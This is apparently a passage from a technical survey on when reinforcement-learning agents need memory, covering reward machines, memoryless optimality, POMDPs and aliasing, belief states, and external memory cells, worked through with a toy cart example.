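Some goals specify the order of events, such as visiting A and then B. An agent at a junction between A and B has to know whether it has visited A yet. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators for "eventually", "always" and "until".

Some goals in this language don't need memory. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) discusses reachability goals (get to a target) and reach-avoid goals (get there without entering a bad state). Both become ordinary reward problems if the run ends at the first target or bad state and reaching a target gives a reward of 1. Computing the best policies takes polynomial time, while for temporal logic in general the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

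The cart's original task also requires visiting two places in order, L and then U. The agent needs no memory for it because the load shows whether the cart has been to L since it was last at U. If the cart carried nothing and the reward depended on the order of visits, its position alone would not show whether it was on the way out or on the way back.

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove study rewards that depend on the history as well as the current state. They write the conditions for reward in a temporal logic that refers only to the past. Under one formula, the agent receives a reward only the first time a condition G holds, which fits the delivery half of the deliver-once goal. Under others, it receives a reward for G at most once every k steps, or only within k steps of a request. The relevant history for the first formula is one bit, which records whether G has already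 held.

### Adding the missing quantity to the state

The usual fix is to expand the state to include whatever the goal refers to, such as the time left or the stock. For goals that depend on a sequence of events, a standard tool is the reward machine, a small finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a set of final states (which may be empty), a rule that changes the machine state when certain events occur, and a rule that sets the rewards in each machine state. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has the coffee, then moves to its second state, where it gives a reward when the robot reaches the office.

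Each state of the combined problem pairs a state of the environment with a state of the machine. Transitions and rewards depend only on the current pair and the action, so the combined problem is an MDP and the theorem applies again.

For the deliver-once goal, the machine has two states, "before" and "after", and switches to "after" at the first delivery, which gives a reward of 1. After that, each move that ends anywhere except U gives a reward of −1, and further deliveries add no reward. Pairing the cart's four states with the machine's two gives eight states, and the table shows the best move and its value in each, with γ = 0.9.

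| Cart | Before the delivery | After the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| U, empty | right, 0.73 | left, 0 |
| M, empty | right, 0.81 | left, 0 |
| L, loaded | left, 0.90 | left, −1 |
| M, loaded | left, 1 | left, 0 |

A run from U uses only five of the eight pairs, and U is the only place where the cart has to take two different actions. The other three pairs are for getting the cart back if something moves it after the delivery.

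The number of states to add varies a lot with the goal.

| Goal for the cart | Added to the state | States, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering | nothing | 4 |
| Limit expected departures from U | nothing, but the policy randomizes | 4 |
| Deliver once, then stay | one bit | 8 |
| Do as well as possible in ten moves | moves left | 40 |
| Deliver ten loads, then stay | deliveries so far, from 0 to 10 | 44 |
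| Maximize CVaR | the stock | no finite limit |

Finding a small addition by hand can be difficult. Bacchus and colleagues give an algorithm that works backwards from the reward formula to find which facts about the past matter, and labels each state with them. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward if Q holds now and P held two steps ago. The environment has four states, one for each combination of P and Q, and the labelled version has 12. Some formulas need many more labels. If the reward depends on whether P held n steps ago, the agent has to know at which of the last n steps P held, which can take 2ⁿ labels.

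A finite reward machine can't represent every history-dependent reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that such a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a state. A pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite machine, can do some of this counting, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pushdown automata to define rewards.

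### Which objectives need no memory

In *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, Gimbert proves that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless if the objective's payoff has two properties. The first is prefix independence, which means that adding or removing a finite stretch at the beginning of a run doesn't change its payoff. The second is submixing, which means that cutting two runs into pieces and interleaving them never produces a run with a higher payoff than the better of the two.

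Long-run average reward has both properties. So do the highest and lowest reward levels that keep recurring, and the parity objective, which gives each transition a whole number and counts a run as a success if the highest number that recurs forever is odd. Parity objectives can encode temporal logic goals. An automaton records the relevant history, which turns the goal into a parity objective on the combined state of the environment and the automaton. By Gimbert's theorem, this objective needs no further memory. The discounted theorem doesn't cover parity objectives.

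The goal of visiting both ends of the track again and again violates the submixing condition. Suppose the state is just the cart's position, ignoring the load. A run that shuttles between U and M misses the goal, as does one that shuttles between L and M, but interleaving their visits gives a sequence that meets it. A deterministic memoryless policy also misses the goal, because it always turns the same way at M. Randomizing at M fully replaces memory here, because the cart then keeps returning to both ends with probability 1.

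Optimal play for some objectives can require unlimited memory, even with one player and deterministic transitions. *Discounting the Past* (2021) studies one such objective, which gives less weight to older rewards and is prefix-independent but not submixing.

Gimbert's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, discounted reward isn't prefix-independent, because an early delivery changes the total, but maximizing it needs no memory. In *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) mention an exact condition for one-player problems but say it is much harder to check. They also extend Gimbert's theorem to games between two opposing players, where the player who maximizes the payoff still needs no memory.

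### What ordinary rewards can express

A Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition, cannot express every goal. If every optimal policy for a goal needs memory, no Markov reward can express that goal, because some memoryless policy is optimal for any such reward. Markov rewards also cannot express some goals that an agent can achieve without memory.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take a different action in each state. Two deterministic memoryless policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too. Therefore, no Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. An agent could still do the task without memory by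 following either acceptable policy.

In "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward", Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and show that Markov rewards can't express some tasks of each kind. They also give a polynomial-time test that returns a suitable reward when one exists. In most of the small environments they tried, some of the randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

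Markov rewards do much better when the task is to follow one particular memoryless policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other is enough. Skalse and Abate object that this definition of a task is too weak. In a complex environment, a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. By that standard, they find that Markov rewards fail for most risk-sensitive goals. With γ at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to, say, the logarithm of another's. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history.

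*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of stating goals. Reward machines and temporal logic can both express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can't. But unlike Markov rewards, temporal logic can't rank three policies from best to worst when neither the policies nor the environment involves chance, because each policy then either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

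Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, and show that a Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when five axioms hold. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth says that putting the same event at the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor (possibly to zero), but can't reverse it. The deliver-once goal violates the fifth axiom because a round trip that ends in a delivery is better than four moves spent waiting at U, but worse if a delivery has already happened.

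### Does the repair make the theorem trivial?

Someone could object that the theorem is trivial if we may add anything to the state, because putting the whole history into the state makes every policy memoryless by definition. Bowling and colleagues run into the same problem with rewards. With only the first four axioms, we can still define the reward for each event as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. The reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but computing the rewards may require remembering the whole history.

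The theorem is informative when little is added to the state, though the objection is right about the extreme case where the state is the complete history. The deliver-once policy needs eight entries for a run of any length, while a policy that depends on the full history of 20 moves needs over a million. When states are complete histories, no state occurs twice in a run, so an agent that learns about each state separately can't use what it has learned later in the same run.

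*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) reports that combining an environment with a reward machine usually produces a large state space, and that standard learning algorithms lose a lot of reward if they ignore that space's structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues lessen this problem by giving the agent the machine's rules. After one real step, the agent can work out what would have happened in every machine state and learn from all of them.

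Whether the agent needs memory also depends on whether the environment displays the added information. If there is a visible bin at U, the agent can look at it instead of remembering, but otherwise something else has to store the bit. Bacchus and colleagues point out that an agent can track the labels itself by observing the ordinary states as they occur, but then it is using memory, even though its policy is memoryless on the labelled states. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) instead describes adding the correct machine state to the agent's observations, which makes the problem Markov again.

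For an agent without such a display, the theorem gives an upper limit on how much it has to remember. The deliver-once goal needs one bit, and delivering ten loads needs a count with 11 possible values, which fits in four bits. If the bin is out of the agent's sight, the bit is part of the environment's state, but the agent can't use it.

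## What a memoryless agent loses when part of the state is hidden

A bin that the agent can't see is one example of hidden state. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and an observation function to an MDP. The observation function O(o | s) is the probability of perceiving o when the environment is in state s. Transitions and rewards still depend only on the state and the action, but the agent can base its choices only on its observations and its own past actions. A memoryless policy π(a | o) uses only the latest observation.

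An MDP is the special case in which each state has its own observation. States that can produce the same observation are "aliased". A memoryless agent has to treat aliased states alike, even if they call for different actions.

### The cart with its load hidden

Suppose the agent sees the cart's position but not its load. "M empty" and "M loaded" now look the same, although the best move is to go right in one and left in the other. At the two ends, the agent can still choose the best move because the cart's position reveals its load.

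A deterministic memoryless policy always turns the same way at M, so the cart only goes back and forth between M and one end of the track. The agent earns 0 from U, whichever end that is.

Now suppose that the agent goes right at M with probability p, and always moves away from the ends of the track, since pushing against them only causes delay. Starting from U, the cart is at M after one step, three steps, five steps and so on. It has a load there exactly when it went right on its previous visit. A delivery therefore takes a "right" on one visit and a "left" on the next, which has probability p(1 − p). The first delivery can come on the fourth move, so the value from U is

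p(1 − p)(γ³ + γ⁵ + γ⁷ + …) = γ³p(1 − p)/(1 − γ²)

The memoryless agent's value is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.96. An agent that sees the load, or that remembers its last move, gets 2.12. The memoryless agent therefore loses more than half of the value because it lacks one bit of information. In the long run it makes one delivery every eight moves on average, compared with one every four for an agent that has that bit.

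The best p also depends on where the cart starts. A cart that starts at L already has a load on its first visit to M, which adds γ(1 − p) to the value. The best choice from L is p = 0.38, with a value of 1.46, while p = 1/2 gives 1.41. So no memoryless policy is best from both ends, which could not happen in an MDP.

### Why randomizing helps

In an MDP, the occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Since value is linear in the occupancy measure, some corner is always best. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use this argument for average reward and then examine what aliasing changes. The agent must now use the same action probabilities in states that look the same. For the cart, this means

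ν(M empty, right) / ν(M empty) = ν(M loaded, right) / ν(M loaded)

The equation is not linear, and the occupancy measures that satisfy it form a curved set. The average of two achievable occupancy measures may not be achievable, and the best point may not be a corner. An agent that always goes right at M earns 0 from U, as does one that always goes left. An agent that tossed a coin once and kept to the result would also earn 0. An agent that tosses a new coin on each visit earns 0.96, and its occupancy measure is not an average of the measures for always going right and always going left.

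Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, show that value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If only the probabilities at one observation vary, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. If only one state can produce it and there are two actions, shifting probability from one action to the other changes the value in only one direction, so always taking one of the actions is best. In the cart example, two states look like M, and the value is a quadratic in p that peaks in the middle.

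Randomizing can even replace memory completely if delay isn't penalized, as it did for the goal of visiting both ends of the track. Cifuentes gives a similar example, in which two states on the way to a goal look the same but need different actions.

In other problems, a memoryless agent does better by choosing a safer action. Montúfar and colleagues describe two aliased states in which a correct guess earns a large reward and a wrong guess a large penalty. A third action has a moderate penalty in both states and leads to a reward. If the penalty for a wrong guess is large enough, the third action is the best memoryless choice, although an agent that could see the state would never take it.

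### How large the loss can be

The loss has no general limit, as a small environment in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows. It has two actions and two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. The last column of the table uses R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

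| Agent | Return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts optimally | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternates its actions, with an unlucky first choice | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Picks either action with probability 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, with a lucky first choice | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The alternating agent has to remember only its last action. When γ is above 1/2, every gap in the table grows with R, and the first gap, 2R, does so for any γ. Singh and colleagues conclude that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, and deterministic ones arbitrarily worse than randomized ones. Even with R fixed at 1, the gap between alternating and randomizing grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the randomizing agent falls further behind at each step. Growth with R alone may be weaker support for the word "arbitrarily", since multiplying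 all rewards by a large number would make any loss large.

They also prove that when part of the state is hidden, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, as with the cart. They therefore recommend average reward per step as the objective, since it doesn't depend on the starting state in environments where every policy keeps returning to every state. By that standard, p = 1/2 is the best choice for the cart from either end.

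Hidden state also misleads some learning algorithms. TD(0), a standard method for estimating values, updates its estimate for one observation using the reward and its estimate for the next observation. In an example from the same paper, two observations lead without reward to a third, which covers two states. The first observation always leads to the state that is followed by a reward of 2, and the second does not. TD(0) gives the first two observations the same value because it updates both using its single estimate for the third. Averaging complete returns would reveal the difference in their values.

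These are worst cases, chosen to make a point. Peshkin and colleagues remark that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

Hidden state makes a good policy much harder to find than in an MDP, even when the agent has no memory. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) cites a 1994 result by Littman that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets a given cost target is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a proposed policy meets the target, but nobody knows a fast way to find one that does in general.

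Vlassis and colleagues prove that the search is also NP-hard for randomized policies, even when the agent is "blind", meaning that it observes nothing and draws its action from the same probabilities at every step. They start from the well-known hard problem of finding the largest set of vertices, no two of them joined, in a graph where each vertex has three neighbours. They turn the graph into an MDP with one state and one action for each vertex. Choosing a vertex always moves the agent there, and the agent is penalized if it chooses its current vertex or a neighbour of that vertex.

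Because the agent can't see where it is, its successive choices are independent draws. Its cost, apart from a constant, is the probability that two draws give the same vertex or neighbouring ones. A 1965 theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that the lowest possible probability is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set with no two vertices joined. The agent achieves this by drawing uniformly from such a set. Anyone who could compute the best policy's cost could therefore compute k. An agent that remembered its last choice would have a much easier task, because in a graph with more than four vertices it could always pick a vertex that was neither the last one nor a neighbour of it.

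The best probabilities can also involve square roots. Vlassis and colleagues use this to show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. Nobody has shown that this simpler-looking problem is in NP.

Allowing unlimited memory makes the worst case even harder. Müller and Montúfar cite results showing that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete for a finite number of steps and undecidable for an infinite number. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with a fixed number k of memory states is a memoryless policy on a larger POMDP, whose states pair an environment state with a memory state. The hardness results for memoryless policies therefore also apply to policies with fixed memory.

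Several recent methods make the search practical for smaller problems. Müller and Montúfar express it as maximizing a linear function under polynomial constraints, and use this to solve a grid navigation problem. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) adapt policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For runs of fixed length, they look for deterministic policies that use the latest observation and the step number.

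In an MDP, policy iteration can improve the actions for all steps at once. When part of the state is hidden, changing the policy at one step changes the probability of each state given a later observation. The adapted method therefore improves one step at a time and updates its calculations after each change, sweeping forwards through the run and then back. The expected return never falls, but the method can stop at a policy that no single-step change would improve, even though a better policy exists.

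A four-move run of the cart from U has such a trap. The cart delivers only if it goes right on its first visit to M and left on its second. A policy that goes left first and right second earns 0, and changing either choice alone still earns 0.

According to van Zuijlen and Antunes, a method published by Cohen and Parmentier in 2023 found memoryless policies within 20% of the optimal POMDP value in 60% of a large set of test problems. So a memoryless agent often loses little when part of the state is hidden, but the method didn't come that close in the other 40%. They also report that Sinha and colleagues showed in 2024 that policies which vary in a repeating cycle can beat fixed ones. The cart's clock rule is such a policy, and it earns the full 2.12 from U.

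### The absent-minded driver

Decision theorists have studied the same problem since *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver. The driver is on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and passing both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

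This is a POMDP with one observation for both intersections. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would get 4. The term p(1 − p) appears here, as it does for the cart, because success requires two different actions in places that look the same.

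The example is famous for a puzzle about changing one's mind. Suppose the driver considers only plans that don't involve randomizing, and so decides to continue. On reaching an intersection, they think it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, more than the 1 they expect from continuing. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, although they have learned nothing unexpected and their preferences haven't changed.

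Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The randomized plan bears this out if the driver's decision at one intersection does not change his decision at the other. He always reaches the first intersection under that plan and reaches the second two times in three, so the probability of being at the first is 3/5. Exiting now has an expected value of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, and the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

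The answer changes if the driver assumes that a new decision would apply at both intersections. With the same probability of 3/5, the best chance of continuing is then 1/3, so the driver would want to abandon the 2/3 plan too. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues for avoiding the question of what a single decision controls by describing decision problems so that no two decision points on the same path are indistinguishable. The question doesn't arise for a fixed memoryless policy, because whoever sets the policy chooses one p for both intersections, and the best choice is 2/3.

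### Belief states

An agent with memory doesn't have to keep the whole history. It can keep a belief state instead, which is a probability for each hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. If b is the current belief, the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

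Suppose the agent finds the cart at M with a 50% chance of a load, and gets one reading from a scale that is right 80% of the time. If the scale reads "loaded", the probability of a load rises to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the reading is "empty", the probability of a load falls to 0.2. After one more move the cart will be at an end of the track, where the agent knows the load for certain. So when the probability of a load is b, going left is worth b + 0.9 × 2.12, or b + 1.91, and going right is worth 0.9 × 2.62, or 2.36. The agent should go left if b is above 0.45, so the best move depends on the reading.

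The belief state restores the Markov property. Given the action a, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation o depend on the history only through the belief b, and b, a and o together determine the next belief. Badings and colleagues describe a POMDP as equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. This "belief MDP" has infinitely many states, but from a known starting belief the agent can reach only countably many, at most one for each finite history. The countable-state version of the theorem therefore applies, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current belief is optimal.

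Such a policy is memoryless on beliefs, but computing the beliefs takes memory. The formula for b′ contains b, so the agent has to keep the old belief until the next observation arrives. For a cart that starts at U, the belief is always certain and can be stored in one bit. In general, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and the same list may never occur twice. Montúfar and colleagues study memoryless policies partly because updating beliefs can take more computing power and storage than an agent has.

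### An unknown environment is a hidden state too

An agent can see everything around it and still not know how its environment works. Badings and colleagues describe how to treat this uncertainty as partial observability. If the true environment is one of several MDPs with the same states and actions, adding a hidden variable that identifies the true one combines them into a single POMDP.

Take two levers, one of which always pays 1 while the other always pays 0. Each is equally likely to be the one that pays, and nothing in the agent's view shows which it is. A memoryless agent that pulls the left lever with probability q expects

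½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

per pull, whatever q is. An agent that remembers its last pull and payoff can repeat a pull that paid and switch after one that did not. It earns 1/2 on average the first time and 1 every time after that. With γ = 0.9, its value is 9.5, compared with 5 for the memoryless agent.

If the levers are unreliable, a longer memory helps. Suppose one lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%. The rule "repeat after a payoff, otherwise switch" spends 80% of its pulls on the better lever in the long run and averages 0.68 payoffs per pull. An agent that keeps a belief about which lever is better, based on all its pulls, approaches an average of 0.8, while a memoryless agent stays at 0.5.

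Exploration, in the sense of trying things in order to act on the results later, therefore needs memory. A memoryless agent may try both levers, but it can't use the results. If the policy's writer had known which lever gives the reward, they could have written the policy to pull it. But a fixed memoryless policy can't contain information that became available only after it was written.

An agent needs memory to learn from its mistakes for the same reason. In another example from Montúfar and colleagues, the environment is in one of n states that look the same. Only the action that matches the state earns 1 and moves the environment to a new random state. Any other action earns −1 and changes nothing. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly at random each time, so it can repeat an action that has just failed. With ten states, it succeeds on 10% of attempts. An agent that avoids actions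 that have failed since its last success needs 5.5 attempts per success on average, so it succeeds on about 18% of them. A language-model planner without its history can also repeat a failed step.

### Whether competent agents must have memory

An agent can behave optimally if it uses memory to maintain a belief state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks the converse question, whether an agent that performs well must have something like a belief state. The agents in this work may randomise their actions and need not be optimal.

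In Nayebi's method, a test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and the agent bets on whether the result will fall in that set. Its regret on a bet is 1 minus the ratio of its probability of winning to the best achievable probability. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the result of a test falls in the set with probability at least 1/2 + m after one history and at most 1/2 − m after the other. The correct bets are then opposite. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must choose each bet with the same probability after both, so its two probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1.

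The theorem turns this into a lower bound on average regret over a chosen distribution of history pairs and tests:

average regret ≥ q × 2m/(1 + 2m)

Here q is the probability of drawing a test that calls for opposite bets, with margin m, on two histories that the agent's memory does not distinguish. If the average regret is low, q must be low, so the memory must distinguish most of the histories that matter to the bets.

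Suppose the cart's load is hidden, and a light at U flashes with probability 80% after a delivery and 20% after an empty arrival. At M, the agent bets on whether the light will flash if it goes left. It may have reached M from U or from L. An agent that remembers where it came from wins 80% of its bets. A memoryless agent wins 50% when the two histories are equally common, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. The bound is also 0.375, with q = 1 and m = 0.3.

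This result is limited to what the tests cover, so the agent does not need to track the load if no bet depends on it. Bets at even odds reveal only which result the agent thinks is more likely, and Nayebi shows that optimal answers to all such bets may still not determine the exact probabilities. Recovering the probabilities takes a series of bets against lotteries with different chances of winning. "Belief-like" memory therefore means memory that preserves the distinctions tested, which may be much less than a full belief state.

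Cifuentes proves a related theorem that extends *General agents need world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and Abel, to hidden states and randomized policies. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent must achieve each goal, up to a certain complexity, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability, where δ is below 1/2. Someone who can question such an agent can then estimate the environment's transition probabilities. This is easy to mistake for a result about memory.

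In each question, the agent's first action commits it to predicting either that an action in a given state will lead to a given next state at most k times in n attempts, or that it will do so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent's preference changes gives the estimate of the transition probability. With δ = 0.2, n = 100 and a true probability of 1/2, the error is at most 0.09.

After that first action, an optimal agent can ignore its observations and move at random. It will eventually make all n attempts, because the goals have no deadline. It only has to remember that the first move is over. The transition probabilities don't change during the run, so fixed parameters can store them. The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent knows its environment, but not that it keeps track of the hidden state. Cifuentes also notes that the goals refer to hidden states, so the agent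 may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, the result could fail. For example, if all states looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

Nayebi's theorem requires information about the past, but that information can be stored inside or outside the agent. The paper calls it the agent's internal memory, but its mathematical definition of memory is any function M(h) of the history h through which the policy chooses its bets. A record outside the agent fits this definition if the agent can see it. Suppose the agent makes a chalk mark at M whenever it leaves for L and wipes it off on its way back to U. The mark shows whether the cart has a load, so the two histories no longer end in the same observation, and M(h) can be the latest observation.

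## How writing to the environment gives a memoryless agent memory

The chalk mark helps because the agent can change something now that it will see later. The same method works for any memoryless agent if we add memory cells to the environment, such as a row of switches that are each set to 0 or 1, and give the agent actions that change them. The agent sees the cells at every step, so it observes a pair (o, m), where o is the ordinary observation and m is the setting of the cells.

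The policy is still a fixed rule that uses only the latest observation. But m depends on what the agent wrote earlier, which depended on what it had seen, so the agent's moves can now depend on events far in the past. An observer who could see the cart but not the cells would see an agent that appears to remember those events.

One bit is enough for the cart with its load hidden. The bit is 0 when the cart is empty and 1 when the cart is loaded.

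| Observation | Move | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| U, either bit | right | 0 |
| M, bit 0 | right | 0 |
| L, either bit | left | 1 |
| M, bit 1 | left | 1 |

If the agent can write while it moves, the cart runs the four-move cycle and its value from U returns to 2.12, the same as when the load is visible. The best memoryless policy without the bit gets 0.96. The bit's starting value doesn't matter if the cart starts at U or L, because the agent rewrites the bit there before it needs it.

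The same bit also works for the deliver-once goal when the agent can't see the bin. The only entry that changes is U with bit 1, where the agent now pushes left and leaves the bit alone. At M the bit shows whether the cart is loaded, and at U it shows whether the cart has delivered. This time the bit has to start at 0, since a cart that started at U with bit 1 would never leave.

In the original version of the cart, the visible load already served as memory. The agent wrote to it by driving to L and erased it by driving to U.

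### Where the idea comes from

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Littman about a hypothetical agent that could learn to control an external binary memory. Peshkin and colleagues say Littman searched through possible policies for an environment whose workings were fully known, though their bibliography lists a different Littman paper, on games, apparently by mistake. Peshkin and colleagues also mention earlier uses in classifier systems, learning programs built from if-then rules, and a 1998 thesis by Mario Martín. Martín's agents learned without a model of the environment, but he assumed that some deterministic policy always reached the goal within a set number of steps, and he didn't require short routes.

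Peshkin and colleagues call such policies "stigmergic", a term from biology. According to *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building, with the results of earlier work prompting the next piece. Peshkin and colleagues give everyday examples: writing a grocery list, tying a string around a finger, and putting a book by the door to avoid forgetting it. In each case, a person changes what they will see later so that reacting to it will be enough.

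Whether memory is external depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary. In the design of Peshkin and colleagues, the cells and a memoryless learner together form a larger agent that has memory. The mathematics is the same whether the cells are chalk marks on a track or registers in the cart's own computer. Müller and Montúfar rely on this when they argue that results about memoryless policies also matter for agents with finite memory.

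### The formal version

Toro Icarte and colleagues define an external memory as (M, W, Γ, η), where M is a finite set of memory states, W is a finite set of write actions, and η gives the probability of each starting memory state. The update rule Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′) is the probability that the memory goes from m to m′ when the agent writes w. This probability can also depend on the observation o, action a, reward r and next observation o′ at that step.

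For the cart's bit, M and W are both {0, 1}, and the rule sets m′ equal to w. Other memories give the agent less freedom. A sliding window has only one write action, which stores the latest observation and drops the oldest.

The environment and the memory together form a new POMDP, in which the agent observes (o, m) and chooses a pair (a, w). A state of the new process is a triple (s, m, o), and the probability of moving to (s′, m′, o′) is

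P(s′ | s, a) × O(o′ | s′) × Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

The state has to include the observation because the memory may store it, and the stored copy must match what the agent saw.

This process is usually not an MDP, because the contents of the cells can be wrong. The cart and its bit have eight joint states but only six observations, since at M each bit value covers both a loaded cart and an empty one. Under the policy in the table, a cart that starts at U never reaches the mismatched states. But if it starts at M with a load and the bit at 0, it goes back to L first and gets a value of 2.36 instead of 2.91. The theorem about MDPs therefore doesn't guarantee that a memoryless policy on (o, m) is optimal.

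Adding memory can't lower the best achievable value, because the agent can ignore the cells. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give a condition under which the best memoryless policy on (o, m) is as good as the best policy with the full history. They call a memory "sufficiently expressive" if there is a rule for writing, based on the current memory state, observation and action, under which two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different belief states never lead to the same memory state.

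The proof uses the fact that some optimal policy for the original problem depends only on the belief state. If the memory is expressive enough, the pair (o, m) determines the belief state, so a memoryless agent can look at the pair, take the optimal action for that belief state, and write according to the rule.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a binary memory meets the condition if it has at least

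⌈log₂ |O|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉

bits. Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions, u is the largest number of different beliefs possible after any one observation, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The agent writes before it sees the next observation, so it stores its last belief, observation and action, and works out the new belief once that observation arrives. For a cart that starts at U, the formula gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, although one bit already meets the condition.

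The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example with the scale, going left was best whenever the probability of a load was above 0.45. An agent that will get no more readings therefore doesn't need to distinguish 0.6 from 0.8, but a sufficiently expressive memory must still distinguish them. If infinitely many beliefs are possible after some observation, no finite memory meets the condition, even when a few bits would be enough to act well.

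### What writing costs

Peshkin and colleagues consider two ways of adding L bits. In the first, the agent gets L new actions, each of which changes one bit and takes up a time step. In the second, every action combines a move with a new setting for all the bits, which multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ. With the cart's two moves and ten bits, the first way gives 12 actions and the second gives 2,048. Both ways multiply the number of observations by 2ᴸ, in this case from 3 to 3,072.

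The design with fewer actions is slower. If each write takes a step, the cart needs a cycle of six: right, right, write 1, left, left, write 0. Starting from U with the bit at 0, it makes its first delivery on the fifth step and then one every six steps, so its value is

γ⁴ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁶ + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁶) = 0.6561 / 0.4686 ≈ 1.40

This is still well above 0.96. If the bit starts at 1, the cart has to reset it before leaving U, which lowers the value to 1.26. The two writes make the round trip 50% longer on a track with three locations, but only 10% longer on one with eleven.

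Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer the design with fewer actions, and suggest not discounting the steps spent on writing. The cart's value is then 2.12 again, because only the four moves count. Leaving out the discount makes sense if writing takes almost no time. If a write takes as long as a move, the cart still delivers only once every six steps, and leaving out the discount hides the delay.

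### Finite-state controllers

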